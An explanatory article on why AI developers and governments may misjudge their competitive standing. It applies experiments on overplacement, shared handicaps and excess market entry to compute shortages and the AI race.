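# How developers and states misjudge their relative position in AI competition

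## What it means to misjudge one's position in a competition

Companies and governments that compete over artificial intelligence have to judge their strength against rivals they can only partly observe. Their spending, release dates and attitudes to regulation depend on that judgment. Psychologists and economists have studied similar judgments, mostly in students, and have often found that people give their own circumstances more weight than their competitors'. This tendency could mislead an AI company. If every frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) lost a fifth of its chips tomorrow, none would have fewer chips relative to the others than before, but a developer that focused on its own loss might conclude that it had fallen behind.

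The competing developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX. These developers or their parent companies, along with the chip designer Nvidia, are the six firms that have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a note from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the top two places in mid-November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. In China, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu build strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports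 that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public American model first reached 93 days earlier. The American and Chinese governments also compete, and each writes rules for its own developers.

### A fifth fewer chips

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much compute each of the five American developers used in December 2025. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models, and it is measured here in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. The first column of figures below gives the median estimates, and the other two are calculated from them.

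| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | After losing a fifth | Share of the five's total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,394,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,266,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 952,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 797,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 492,000 | 10% |

Every developer in the table would be able to do less than before, which is a fall in absolute capability. Their relative positions, meaning how far each is ahead of or behind its rivals, would barely change. OpenAI would still have about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic, though its lead would shrink from 553,000 chips to about 442,000.

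The worldwide loss of a fifth is a shared constraint, which limits all competitors, as a global chip shortage or a rule that binds everyone would. An unequal constraint affects only one competitor, or one much more than another. Export controls are the usual example. Whether a constraint is shared or unequal depends on which rivals are being compared. If only the five American developers lost a fifth of their chips, the loss would be shared among them but unequal between them and Moonshot.

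The same constraint can affect developers unequally. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving its users. If it lost 20% of its compute and took the whole loss out of research to keep serving every user, its research compute would fall by two fifths, from 50% of the original total to 30%. With the same loss, a developer that had devoted 80% of its compute to research would go from 80% to 60%, losing only a quarter of its research compute.

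Some labs could replace the lost chips more easily than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own a great many chips and use only some of them for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there would be other chips to bid for. A rich lab might outbid other renters, or a parent company might move chips from its advertising business to its lab. The cut could well change how the five labs rank, but it could not worsen all of their positions relative to one another.

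### The sum-to-100% check

In any competition with exactly one winner, the competitors' true chances of winning add up to 100%, so with five competitors the average chance is 20%, both before and after a common handicap. *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, 2003) uses this as its standard for telling when a group of competitors is in error. It also notes that a common handicap can still shift chances from one competitor to another. For example, severe cold at a marching band contest might make every band sound terrible, which hurts the good bands more than the poor ones.

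Suppose that the true chances of five developers are 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8%. A chip shortage might change them to 30, 23, 20, 15 and 12%. This moves some of the top two developers' chances to the bottom two, but the total is still 100%. Suppose instead that each developer thinks mainly of its own difficulties and subtracts five points from its own original chance. The estimates are now 30, 20, 15, 7 and 3%, which add up to only 75%, so at least one developer must be too pessimistic. Experimenters have found such drops, and corresponding rises when everyone receives an advantage, a pattern called the shared-circumstance effect.

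The check has two limits that matter for AI. It shows that someone in the group is wrong, but not who. It also works only if the competition has exactly one winner, whereas several AI companies might prosper, or none might reach the goal they are all pursuing. If winning means being the first to build a certain kind of system before 2030, a chip shortage can lower every developer's chance of winning by making it more likely that nobody succeeds in time. Executives at every company may therefore be right that the shortage makes them less likely to succeed, but they cannot all be right that it makes them less likely to beat the others.

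### What one can be wrong about

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them. Overestimation is believing that one's own absolute performance is better than it is, like a student who thinks she answered five questions correctly when she answered three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others, and underplacement is wrongly believing that one is worse. Their measure of overplacement corrects for real differences in performance:

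overplacement = (own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

A negative result means underplacement. Suppose a developer expects its next model to score 50 on a test and a rival's model to score 60, but both score 40. The developer has overestimated its own model's score by 10 points. It has also underplaced itself by 10, because it expected to trail by 10 points and instead tied.

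On hard tasks, people often overestimate their own performance while underestimating how they rank against others. Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50, yet they wrongly placed themselves below others. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed. The students scored 8.86 on average, believed they had scored 8.64, and placed themselves too high. A company that promises too much about its own technology may therefore still underestimate its rank.

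One way a developer or state can misjudge its position in AI competition is to be wrong about where it stands now. *Myopic biases in competitions* (2008) reports laboratory and field studies in which people were more confident when their own side was strong, however strong the opposition was. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government that wrongly believes it is in a close arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. But anyone who claims that a developer or state has made this error needs a measure of its true position, and the measures used in AI change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its main index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model went from 3 points to 12.

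A competitor can also know its current rank but misjudge how a constraint will affect its position. For example, a developer that knows it is third might expect a worldwide chip shortage to drop it out of contention. It is mistaken if the shortage slows its rivals just as much.

A developer or state may also misjudge how many strong rivals it will face. A company deciding whether to build a frontier model might rate its own team correctly but forget that the others who choose to compete are also skilled and confident. Economists call this reference-group neglect. Misjudging rivals can lead to too many entrants or too few. Collins's *Overconfidence* summarises market-entry experiments in which people placed themselves too high in easy markets and too low in hard ones, and too few entered when the market looked difficult.

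### Bias, inference and exaggeration

Bias is only one possible reason a competitor's stated view of its position turns out wrong. Windschitl and his colleagues proposed two kinds of bias, egocentrism and focalism. Egocentrism is the tendency to give facts about oneself more weight than facts about others when comparing the two. For example, a musician remembers her own stiff fingers at earlier cold-weather contests but has no such memories of other bands. Focalism depends on which outcome the question asks about. Someone estimating her own chance of winning thinks about evidence for that outcome and neglects evidence about the alternatives. If focalism is at work, asking about the rival's chance of winning should draw attention to the rival.

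Sensible reasoning from poor information can produce the same error. Moore and Healy showed how with a simple model in which every quiz score is the sum of two parts, the easiness of the quiz, which is common to everyone, and a personal part made up of luck and skill. Suppose a student expects an average score of 5 before the quiz and then learns that she got 1. She cannot tell how much of this was a hard quiz and how much was her own bad performance. Her best estimate of another student's score lies between her old expectation and her own result:

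expected score of another student = w × 5 + (1 − w) × 1, where w = v(personal) / (v(personal) + v(quiz))

Here v(personal) is the variance of the personal part, or how much students differ from one another, and v(quiz) is the variance of the easiness, or how much quizzes differ. If the two are equal, w is one half, so she expects others to have scored 3 and concludes that she is two points behind. If everyone got 1 because the quiz was hard, every student wrongly draws this conclusion, although none of them reasoned badly. Such errors cancel out over a long series of hard and easy quizzes, but they may not in a single competition, so estimates that add up to less than 100% on one occasion don't prove bias.

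AI developers have this kind of poor information. A company whose training run is delayed by a chip shortage knows the details of its own delay but has to guess at its rivals' delays. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so outsiders must infer this from electricity and spending. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which is too wide to show whether it or OpenAI had more. Rivals may know more than Epoch AI does, but they probably don't know everything.

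Even in the psychology research, bias is hard to separate from inference. Windschitl and his colleagues traced egocentrism partly to people's greater knowledge of themselves, and *Myopic biases in competitions* likewise attributes the effect it reports to people having better information about their own side. In practice, an error of inference should shrink as a competitor learns more about its rivals. If the error persists when the competitor knows the rival well and knows that both face the same handicap, bias becomes the better explanation.

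Finally, the speaker may not believe the claim. A developer benefits from sounding far ahead when it is raising money, and from sounding as though a foreign rival is about to overtake it when it is resisting a law. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives OpenAI as an example of a company that has opposed rules, including some on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt American prospects in a race with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit from it through investments or lighter regulation. Such claims may still be true, but a company would have the same reason to make them whether or not it believed them, so public statements are weak evidence of what leaders think.

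Private statements are better evidence, though not by as much as one might hope. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports that in December 2018 Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and had left its board that February, wrote in an email that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google and DeepMind "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". His estimate was conditional, and OpenAI did change, setting up a profit-making arm in March 2019 to raise far more money, so its position today does not show that he underplaced it. Musk may also have had a purpose in being so bleak. OpenAI, his opponent in court, says he had claimed in January 2018 that it was on a path to certain failure unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. If his estimate served to support that demand, it is hard to read as a plain report of what he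 believed, even in a private email.

Few researchers have measured what people inside AI companies or governments believe about their own competitive position. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with elite AI researchers, including some of the relevant people, but the interviews were about automating AI research, and the interviewers claim no consensus among those they spoke to. The most relevant remark came from a professor from China, who said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and want to make money, but this describes a motive and doesn't estimate rank. The controlled evidence comes largely from students taking quizzes and imagining exams. Executives and ministers have analysts whose job is to watch the competition, and there is little evidence on how much difference that makes.

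## Experiments on handicaps and advantages that all competitors share

The main evidence for the shared-circumstance effect comes from six experiments that Windschitl and colleagues ran with students at the universities of Illinois and Iowa. In the simplest one, 46 students imagined being average members of a sociology class whose professor gave each grade to a fixed share of students. One group read that the professor had fallen behind and would use the review sessions before the final exam to teach new material. Another group read that the professor had dropped a unit to make more time for review, and a control group read neither.

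On average, students who lost the review sessions expected to finish at the 61st percentile of the class, students in the control group at the 68th, and students who gained review time at the 71st. On a measure that combined this rank with two other predictions, only the students who lost the sessions differed from the control group by a statistically significant amount. Even they expected, on average, to finish above the middle of the class, so a shared handicap can reduce overconfidence without eliminating it.

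The researchers then gave 89 students a list of events in an imagined psychology course and asked how each would affect their chance of finishing in the top half. In one event, the instructor gave everyone an exam meant for graduate students. Seventy students thought this would hurt their chance, 17 thought it would make no difference, and only 2 thought it would help. But half the class finishes in the top half whatever the exam, so a harder exam can't hurt some students' chances without helping others'.

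The students also judged how their chances would change if the instructor added ten points to everyone's final score. Forty-five of the 89 thought this would help them finish in the top half, although it would leave the order of the class unchanged. Forty-two correctly said it would make no difference, but 29 of those 42 thought the graduate-level exam would hurt their chances. These 29 seem to have understood that a shared change cancels out when the arithmetic was plain, but to have missed this when they had to imagine the consequences.

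### A trivia game with one rival

Those students only imagined competing, and each was up against a whole class, which is harder to picture than a single person. Windschitl and colleagues therefore brought 50 students into the laboratory in pairs, let each pair talk for five minutes, and told them they were about to play each other at trivia. Whoever answered more questions on a topic would win it, with tie-breakers if needed. Before playing, the students judged their chance of winning each of 30 possible topics. Fifteen were easy, such as fast food chains and television sitcoms, and 15 were hard, such as baroque music and home insurance.

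About half of the students answered in percentages. On average, they gave themselves a 19% chance of winning a hard topic and a 63% chance of winning an easy one. The true average is 50% in both cases, because one of the two players has to win. The other students used a seven-point scale and showed the same pattern. All 50 students were more confident, on average, about the easy topics than the hard ones.

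Either egocentrism or focalism could explain this. A student who judges her own chance of winning is thinking about both herself and the outcome named in the question. To separate the two explanations, the researchers recruited 160 more students and asked half of them to judge their rival's chance of winning instead of their own.

If focalism were the whole explanation, a student asked about her rival's chances would think about how little the rival knows of baroque music and rate them low. If egocentrism were the whole explanation, she would think about how little she herself knows and rate the rival's chances high, making as large an error as she would about her own. The first two rows of the table show the results, and the last two come from a further experiment in which 54 students imagined playing either a stranger or a friend.

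| Chance that the students judged | Hard topics | Easy topics |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, against a student they had just met | 24.8% | 55.0% |
| The rival's, where the rival was a student they had just met | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| Their own, against an imagined stranger | 30.5% | 62.3% |
| Their own, against an imagined friend | 45.0% | 55.8% |

Students gave their rivals a better chance on hard topics than on easy ones, so egocentrism affected their answers even when the question was about someone else. But the difference was only 9 points, compared with 30 when they judged their own chances. Because merely changing the question shrank the effect so much, focalism must also have contributed.

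The students' written explanations fit this. Of their references to either player, 91% were to themselves when they were asked about their own chances, and 80% were to themselves when they were asked about the rival's chances.

The students believed that hard topics were hard for their rival too. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own knowledge of these topics at 2.1 and their rival's at 2.5. But they almost entirely ignored what they believed about the rival when they judged their own chances.

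The effect was much weaker when students knew their rival well. The gap between easy and hard topics was about 32 points against a stranger and 11 against a friend. Students rated a friend's knowledge about the same as a stranger's, but they gave it more weight when judging who would win.

### Bets at poker

Predicting that one will probably lose has no consequences, so the researchers also studied how people behaved when they had something at stake. They taught 97 students five-card draw poker and had them play in groups of three to five, with 50 chips each. In half of the hands, ten of the 52 cards were wild, so a player could count them as any card. Wild cards are a shared advantage because every player is equally likely to get one.

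When the wild cards were active, players bet 23% more chips in odd-numbered hands and 29% more in even-numbered ones. Some of the increase could come from misjudging the cards, because three of a kind is a much weaker hand when a fifth of the deck is wild. But players also bet more in the first round, before they had looked at their cards. Bets are only indirect evidence of belief, and some players may have enjoyed the wild-card hands more. Still, the result shows that a shared advantage can affect behaviour as well as questionnaire answers.

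### Counting the rival's loss for less

A simple model captures what these students seem to have done. They compared themselves with the rival, but they gave changes on the rival's side less weight:

felt change in position = own change − k × rival's change

The weight each side gives its rival's gains and losses is k, which is 1 in an accurate comparison. Suppose a shared handicap takes 4 points from both sides and each has a k of ½. Each then feels 2 points worse off (−4 − ½ × (−4) = −2), though their relative position has not changed. If both gain 4 points instead, both feel 2 points better off.

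The same arithmetic applies when a handicap hits one side harder. If a shortage sets one company back 4 points and its rival 6, the company has gained 2 points on the rival. But with a k of one half, it perceives a change of −4 + 3 = −1 and believes it has lost ground. The rival would have to lose more than 8 points for the company to feel that it had gained. Underweighting the rival can therefore hide a real improvement in a company's position, as well as create an imaginary decline.

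### When poor information is enough

Moore and Healy argue that sensible reasoning from poor information is enough to produce the effect, even when people do not neglect their rivals. Their account also covers people who do not yet know their own results. These people keep their estimates close to what they expected beforehand, especially for others, about whom they know less.

Suppose that two people take a test on which each expected both of them to score 50. The test turns out to be hard and both score 30. Neither has seen any results, but each has a fairly good impression of how she did. Each gives that impression a weight of 0.8 when estimating her own score and 0.2 when estimating her rival's, and gives the rest of the weight to her earlier expectation:

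own score = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34

rival's score = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46

Each believes she is 12 points behind, although they are level. Each also overestimates her own score by 4 points, which shows how overestimation and underplacement can occur together. If the test had been easy and both had scored 70, each would have estimated her own score at 66 and the other's at 54, and so believed she was 12 points ahead.

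The weights are not arbitrary. Besides the variance in the ease of the test and the variance in personal skill and luck, they depend on a third variance, v(error), for the error in a test-taker's impression of her own score. The best weights are:

weight for own score = (v(test) + v(personal)) / (v(test) + v(personal) + v(error))

weight for rival's score = v(test) / (v(test) + v(personal) + v(error))

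If the ease of the test accounts for 20% of the variance, skill and luck for 60%, and error for 20%, she gives her impression a weight of 0.8 when estimating her own score and 0.2 when estimating the rival's. The weights differ because only the ease of the test also affects the rival, so a bad impression lowers her estimate of her own score much more. If she knew that skill and luck varied very little, she would give the impression nearly the same weight in both estimates, and the imaginary 12-point gap would almost disappear.

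Before each quiz, Moore and Healy's participants predicted their own score and that of another participant chosen at random, and afterwards they estimated both again. Their predictions influenced their later estimates of the other person's score more than those of their own. The students who were least sure of the other person's score also tended to make the largest errors in judging how they compared, both too high and too low.

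The two explanations differ in what a competitor believes about the rival. On Moore and Healy's account, a competitor facing a hard test thinks the rival did better than she did, and one facing an easy test thinks the rival did worse. On the weighting account, she may think they did equally well or badly but fail to use that belief.

The trivia players' beliefs about easy topics favour the weighting account. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their rival's knowledge of those topics slightly above their own, at 5.0 against 4.9, but still gave themselves a 55% chance of winning, which poor information about the rival does not explain. However, Rose and Windschitl (2008) acknowledge in *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* that predicted scores might have shown differences between self and rival that these ratings do not.

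Moore and Healy's results are hard to explain with the weighting account. Their students estimated their own score and someone else's separately, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. The students placed themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones, and faulty weighing of self against rival cannot explain this because they were never asked to compare the two. But Moore and Healy concede that people usually misplace themselves more when asked for a direct comparison, which their theory cannot explain. Both processes are probably real, and how much each contributes may depend on the question asked.

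### Reasons to give oneself more weight

Giving more weight to beliefs about oneself than to beliefs about a rival can be partly rational. A student may believe that she and her rival both know little about European politics, but she is sure about herself and only guessing about the rival, so it makes sense for her to rely more on the belief about herself. Rose and Windschitl distinguish this from a mere habit of thinking about oneself, which would only make judgments worse. The experiment with friends and strangers fits the rational explanation quite well, since familiarity changed how much students relied on their beliefs about the rival more than it changed the beliefs.

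Windschitl and colleagues accept that some of the effect may have a rational basis, but they point to two results that don't. The students who expected to benefit from ten extra points for everyone were not missing any information about their classmates that could have mattered. Students also had no good reason to answer so inconsistently when asked about their own chance and their rival's. On hard topics, the average chances they gave themselves and their rivals added up to only 82%.

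### What competitors learn from feedback

Most real competitors meet more than once, which gives them a chance to notice their mistakes. To test whether they do, Rose and Windschitl had pairs of students play several rounds of the trivia game. In the full-feedback version, both players learned both scores after each round.

The students learned almost nothing when every round had new topics. The gap between their confidence on easy and hard topics was 35.7 points before the first round and 33.7 before the third, even though by then they had seen several times that when they did badly on a topic, their rival usually did too.

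The researchers then made the task much easier to learn from. In the last of their four studies, 54 students played the same two topics, fast food chains and films of the 1950s, for six rounds. The gap between the two topics shrank from 25.5 points to 9.2, mostly because the students grew more confident about the films. Their average estimate of their chance of winning on that topic rose from 34% to 46%.

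The students also came to give more weight to what they believed about the rival. Rose and Windschitl estimated how strongly students' ratings of their own and their rival's knowledge predicted their judged chances of winning. Ratings of the rival's knowledge had about a tenth as much influence as ratings of their own in the first round, and more than half as much by the sixth. In the weighting model, this means k rose from roughly 0.1 to nearly 0.6.

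Then the students judged their chances on ten topics that they had not played, and the gap jumped to 36.8 points. Because the topics were different, this does not show that the students had become worse than when they started. But students in the earlier study had shown a gap of about 32 points on ten similar topics before they received any feedback. Six rounds of practice had apparently taught the students in the later study nothing that they could use on other topics. Rose and Windschitl's explanation is that these students had become more confident about what this rival knew about fast food and old films, but had not learned that what is hard for them is usually hard for others.

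Moore and Healy's students barely improved at judging their relative performance over 18 quizzes, although they saw another participant's score after every one. They placed themselves 1.46 points too low on the first hard quiz and 1.39 points too low on the sixth. Moore and Healy suggest that the students were already making sensible guesses from poor information. If so, old scores could not help much with a new quiz of unknown difficulty.

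People judge their relative position better when they can see why a rival is struggling. In one experiment, fifty undergraduates competed in pairs at throwing objects onto a target on the floor. Both players in each pair threw an object that was easy to aim, such as a beanbag, and one that was hard to aim, such as a paper plate. At first, players were 18 points more confident of winning with the easy object than with the hard one. The difference fell to 11 points after they had watched each other throw for one round, and to 7 before the sixth round.

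When the players then received new objects, the difference stayed at about 8 points, so this time the lesson carried over. They had already watched each other take a couple of practice throws with them, which must have helped. Even so, players learn much more about why a rival fails at throwing than at trivia, because they can see a paper plate swerve out of her hand and tell that the plate is the problem.

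### A vote between a test and a lottery

In 2005, the researchers Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini tested people's confidence in their relative skill, in some cases with real money at stake. Participants voted on whether a vocabulary test or a die roll would decide who in their group received a bonus. The test rewarded the better half of the group, while the die roll gave each person a 50% chance. Anyone who wanted the money and expected to finish in the top half had reason to choose the test. Most people chose it when the test was easy or the money was imaginary. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% did, which suggested that the shared difficulty had made people underestimate their rank.

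Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the version with a hard test and real money, using an online sample of German speakers. Protte suspected that some people had voted for the die because, with luck, it could pay more than half of the group. One set of participants therefore voted between a test and a lottery like the original, while another set's lottery had exactly 50 winners among 100 people. The change made little difference, with 74% choosing the test over the original kind of lottery and 72% choosing it over the lottery with a fixed number of winners.

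This is the opposite of the original result, but the two tests were not equally hard, which makes it a less serious problem for the shared-circumstance effect. Protte had replaced the vocabulary questions, which people could have looked up online, with word analogies under a time limit. Participants answered 12.8 of 20 questions correctly on average, compared with about 7 in the original hard test. They were also older than the original participants, most were not students, and they were competing against a hundred people they could not see. Protte could not establish which of these differences mattered.

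The participants rated the test as difficult before they took it, but they also predicted that they would get about 14 questions right and that the average person would get 13. People's confidence in beating others may fall when they expect to do badly, rather than when they think a task is difficult. That would matter in AI, where executives may call a problem extremely hard and still expect their own company to make good progress on it.

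Participants were also more likely to vote for the test if they had done well on the three sample questions they saw before voting. Among those who got none right, 10% voted for the test, compared with 44% of those who got one right, 71% of those who got two, and 83% of those who got all three. This was partly sensible, since people who did well on the samples also tended to do well on the test. But the average participant got 2.3 of the three right, and nobody knew how the others had done. Many people were therefore encouraged by a success that most of their rivals had also had.

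Protte also asked people to explain their votes, and many gave reasons that had little to do with how they expected to rank. Some wanted the bonus to depend on their own efforts, some thought it fair to reward merit, and others thought it fairer to give everyone an equal chance. Of those who expected to do no better than the group average, 41% voted for the test anyway. A decision to compete is therefore an imperfect guide to what someone believes about the competition, in both the original vote and the new one.

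### What to expect in AI competition

If AI developers judge their positions as these students did, a shortage that affects all of them should make each one feel at a disadvantage to the others. When chips are hard to get, a company would think mostly about its own late deliveries and cancelled experiments, and much less about its rivals' similar troubles. When money and computing power are plentiful, each company would notice how much more it can do and might conclude that it is ahead. That confidence could draw too many companies into the market, while pessimism during a shortage could make companies and governments resist a limit that would also bind their rivals.

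None of these experiments involved AI developers or governments, so this prediction is extrapolated from other settings. A shortage could also lower companies' confidence without making them pessimistic. They may start out so confident that they still expect to beat most of the others, as the sociology students did when they lost their review sessions.

The effect could be weaker in organisations than among students. The students answered within minutes, about rivals they hardly knew, whereas AI companies employ analysts and can try out the models their competitors sell. Windschitl and colleagues also suspect that the effect fades as people get used to a new circumstance and have time to think about how it affects others, though they did not test this.

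A chip shortage also differs from an exam question, which is the same for every student, because a shortage can hit some companies harder than others. Windschitl and colleagues give the example of a small cyclist who welcomes a headwind because it slows larger riders more. A company with large reserves of chips might welcome a shortage for the same reason, and bias alone would not explain its rivals' worry.

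Other features of AI competition could preserve or strengthen the effect. A company rarely sees how a shortage is holding up its rivals' work, so in this respect shortages resemble the trivia topics in the experiments more than the paper plates. A company that has learned how its rivals coped with scarce chips may also have to learn again how they cope when electricity runs short. Averaging the opinions of several people inside the company would not necessarily help. It can remove errors that differ from person to person, but colleagues who all see their own company's problems at close range are likely to err in the same direction.

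## Experiments on entering a crowded market

The students in the trivia game judged their chances but had to play, whereas companies can choose whether to compete. If many companies overrate their chances, a market can attract more competitors than it can support at a profit, which economists call excess entry. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) recreated the choice of whether to enter a market in eight laboratory sessions of 12 to 16 students each.

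At the start of each round, players learned how many successful entrants the market had room for, a number c that was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each player had $10, and all players decided simultaneously whether to enter. The c highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with the largest share going to the first, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out kept their $10.

Suppose that c is 4 and 11 people enter. The top four gain $20, $15, $10 and $5, while the other seven lose $10 each:

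total profit = $50 − 7 × $10 = −$20

The entrants as a group would have been $20 better off if they had all stayed out. With nine entrants they would have broken even, and with eight they would have made $10 in total. Once a market is full, each additional entrant lowers total profit by $10, so total profit is a good measure of crowding.

Each group played 12 rounds in which players would be ranked by chance and 12 in which they would be ranked by their scores on a set of brain teasers or a quiz on sports and current events. Players made all their decisions before they took the test or learned any ranks. The random rounds served as a control, since someone who enters markets because they like risk should enter under either rule.

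For half of the sessions, the recruiters told potential participants that pay would depend on skill and that very good players might earn a considerable sum. The people who came to these sessions had therefore volunteered for a contest of skill.

| Sessions | Average total profit per round, random rank | Average total profit per round, rank by skill |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | $16.87 | −$1.56 |
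| Ordinary recruitment | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Volunteers who knew that skill would count | $13.96 | −$13.13 |

At $10 per entrant, the overall difference means that roughly two more people entered when rank depended on skill. Among the volunteers, nearly three more entered, which was enough to turn a profit into a loss.

The players predicted the number of entrants well but misjudged how good their rivals were. Camerer and Lovallo asked them to forecast the number of entrants in every round, and on average the forecasts were right to within about half a person. Someone who expects 11 entrants in a market with room for four can work out that the average entrant will lose $1.82. If she enters anyway to make money, she must think that she is better than most of the others.

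### Reference-group neglect

Each volunteer had come because they thought they knew a lot about sports and current events, and so had all the others. Camerer and Lovallo used the term "reference-group neglect" for failing to take this into account. A student who knows more about sports than 80% of her university would probably do well in a quiz against students picked at random. But if only the top 20% volunteer, she will be one of the weakest players, even if she has judged her own knowledge accurately.

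This mistake differs from egocentrism, because a competitor could think hard about other people and still go wrong by considering the wrong ones.

Camerer and Lovallo predicted that people who make this mistake will grow more confident with each round of a competition they win. In a knockout tournament with 64 players, anyone who has won three matches has good reason to think she is one of the better players. But the eight players who remain have all won three matches, and their average chance of winning the next one is 50%, as it was in the first round. A player who keeps comparing herself with the original 64 will miss this.

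No experiment described here followed winners from round to round, but Grieco and Hogarth (2004) tested something similar in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*. Students in Barcelona took either an easy or a hard general knowledge test. They then made six choices between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and a gamble on themselves, in which their chance of winning depended on their rank among the test takers. After learning how many questions they had answered correctly, they made the same six choices again.

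Students who took the easy test bet on themselves an average of 2.63 times out of six before they learned their scores and 3.78 times afterwards. Among those who took the hard test, the average fell from 3.16 to 1.72. An easy test raises everybody's score without improving the average rank, so the students seem to have treated a success they shared with their rivals as an advantage over them. Grieco and Hogarth call this reference-group neglect too, but it is closer to the shared-circumstance effect, since the difficulty was the same for everyone in the room. The result fits the prediction about winners, although a good score doesn't mean that a student beat anyone. Learning their scores also helped individual students somewhat, because their bets then matched their true chances more closely.

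### What founders think about

Some evidence suggests that people starting real businesses reason similarly. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What competition?*, studied founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm but decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups decided mainly on the basis of how capable they thought they were, and gave much less thought to how strong their rivals would be.

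An older survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, which Grieco and Hogarth cite, is consistent with this. In it, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave businesses like theirs such good odds. However, the survey covered only people who had gone ahead with a business, so it would mostly have missed those who thought their chances were poor.

The professionals who decided against founding a firm show that thinking mainly about oneself does not always lead to excess entry. Someone who expects to struggle in a difficult business may stay out without asking whether everyone else would struggle too. Some markets could therefore end up with too few competitors.

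### Easy and hard contests

*Overconfidence and underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) found in the laboratory that people crowded into contests based on easy tests and avoided those based on hard ones. They kept crowding into the easy contests despite twelve rounds of full feedback.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, then tested which kind of overconfidence was responsible. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, each with ten maths and logic puzzles, and divided them into blocks of 40. Each person then chose which quiz to compete on. In each block, one quiz had a $90 prize and the other had a $45 prize, and better-ranked entrants received more tickets in the prize draw. If people cared only about their expected winnings, about two thirds should have chosen the quiz with the larger prize, whether it was the easy one or the hard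 one.

Of the 160 participants, 107 chose the easy quiz. The size of the prize made almost no difference, as 70% of people chose the easy quiz when it carried the larger prize and 64% when it carried the smaller one. Those who chose it had expected winnings of $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. Participants had expected most people to choose the easy quiz, though their average prediction of 59% was somewhat too low.

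How participants thought they compared with other people best predicted which quiz they chose. On average, they placed themselves too high on the easy quiz and too low on the hard one, the same pattern that Moore and Healy found. Overestimating their own scores doesn't explain why they chose the easy quiz, because they underestimated their scores on it. They answered 6.96 questions correctly on average and thought they had answered 5.86. They did overestimate their scores on the hard quiz, believing they had scored 4.60 when they had scored 3.61.

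The people who chose the hard contest were different. The table gives average scores on the hard quiz.

| Hard quiz | People who chose the easy contest | People who chose the hard contest |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 3.31 | 4.23 |
| What they thought they had scored | 4.15 | 5.52 |
| What they thought others had scored | 4.58 | 5.00 |

The people who chose the hard contest thought they had beaten the average participant by about half a question, and they had actually done slightly better than that. So they were not overconfident compared with everyone who took the quiz. But their rivals for the prize were the others who had chosen the hard contest, who were also better than average. Anyone who expected the same half-question advantage over these rivals was showing reference-group neglect. The experiment could not detect this because it asked people to estimate the scores of all participants,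 not just their rivals' scores.

A second experiment, with 160 new participants, let people stay out of both contests and take a 10% chance of $15 instead. Only 24 did so, while 103 entered the easy contest and 33 the hard one. Half of the participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing for themselves, but this had no effect, as about 65% of each half chose the easy contest. Cain and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that people misjudge their rivals when they think about them, rather than that they forget them.

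Better information may therefore help more than a reminder to consider the competition. Moore and Small (2007) found that people misjudge their standing less when they receive accurate information about how others performed.

Cain and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real industries. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries, and compared the answers with the rate at which new firms had started in each. The industries that respondents felt they understood better had more new firms for their size. Restaurants and bars, for example, had 446 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, while livestock farming had 130. This is weak evidence about confidence, because an industry might seem easy because many people enter it, and the respondents were not the people who had started the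 firms.

### Attempts to repeat the original result

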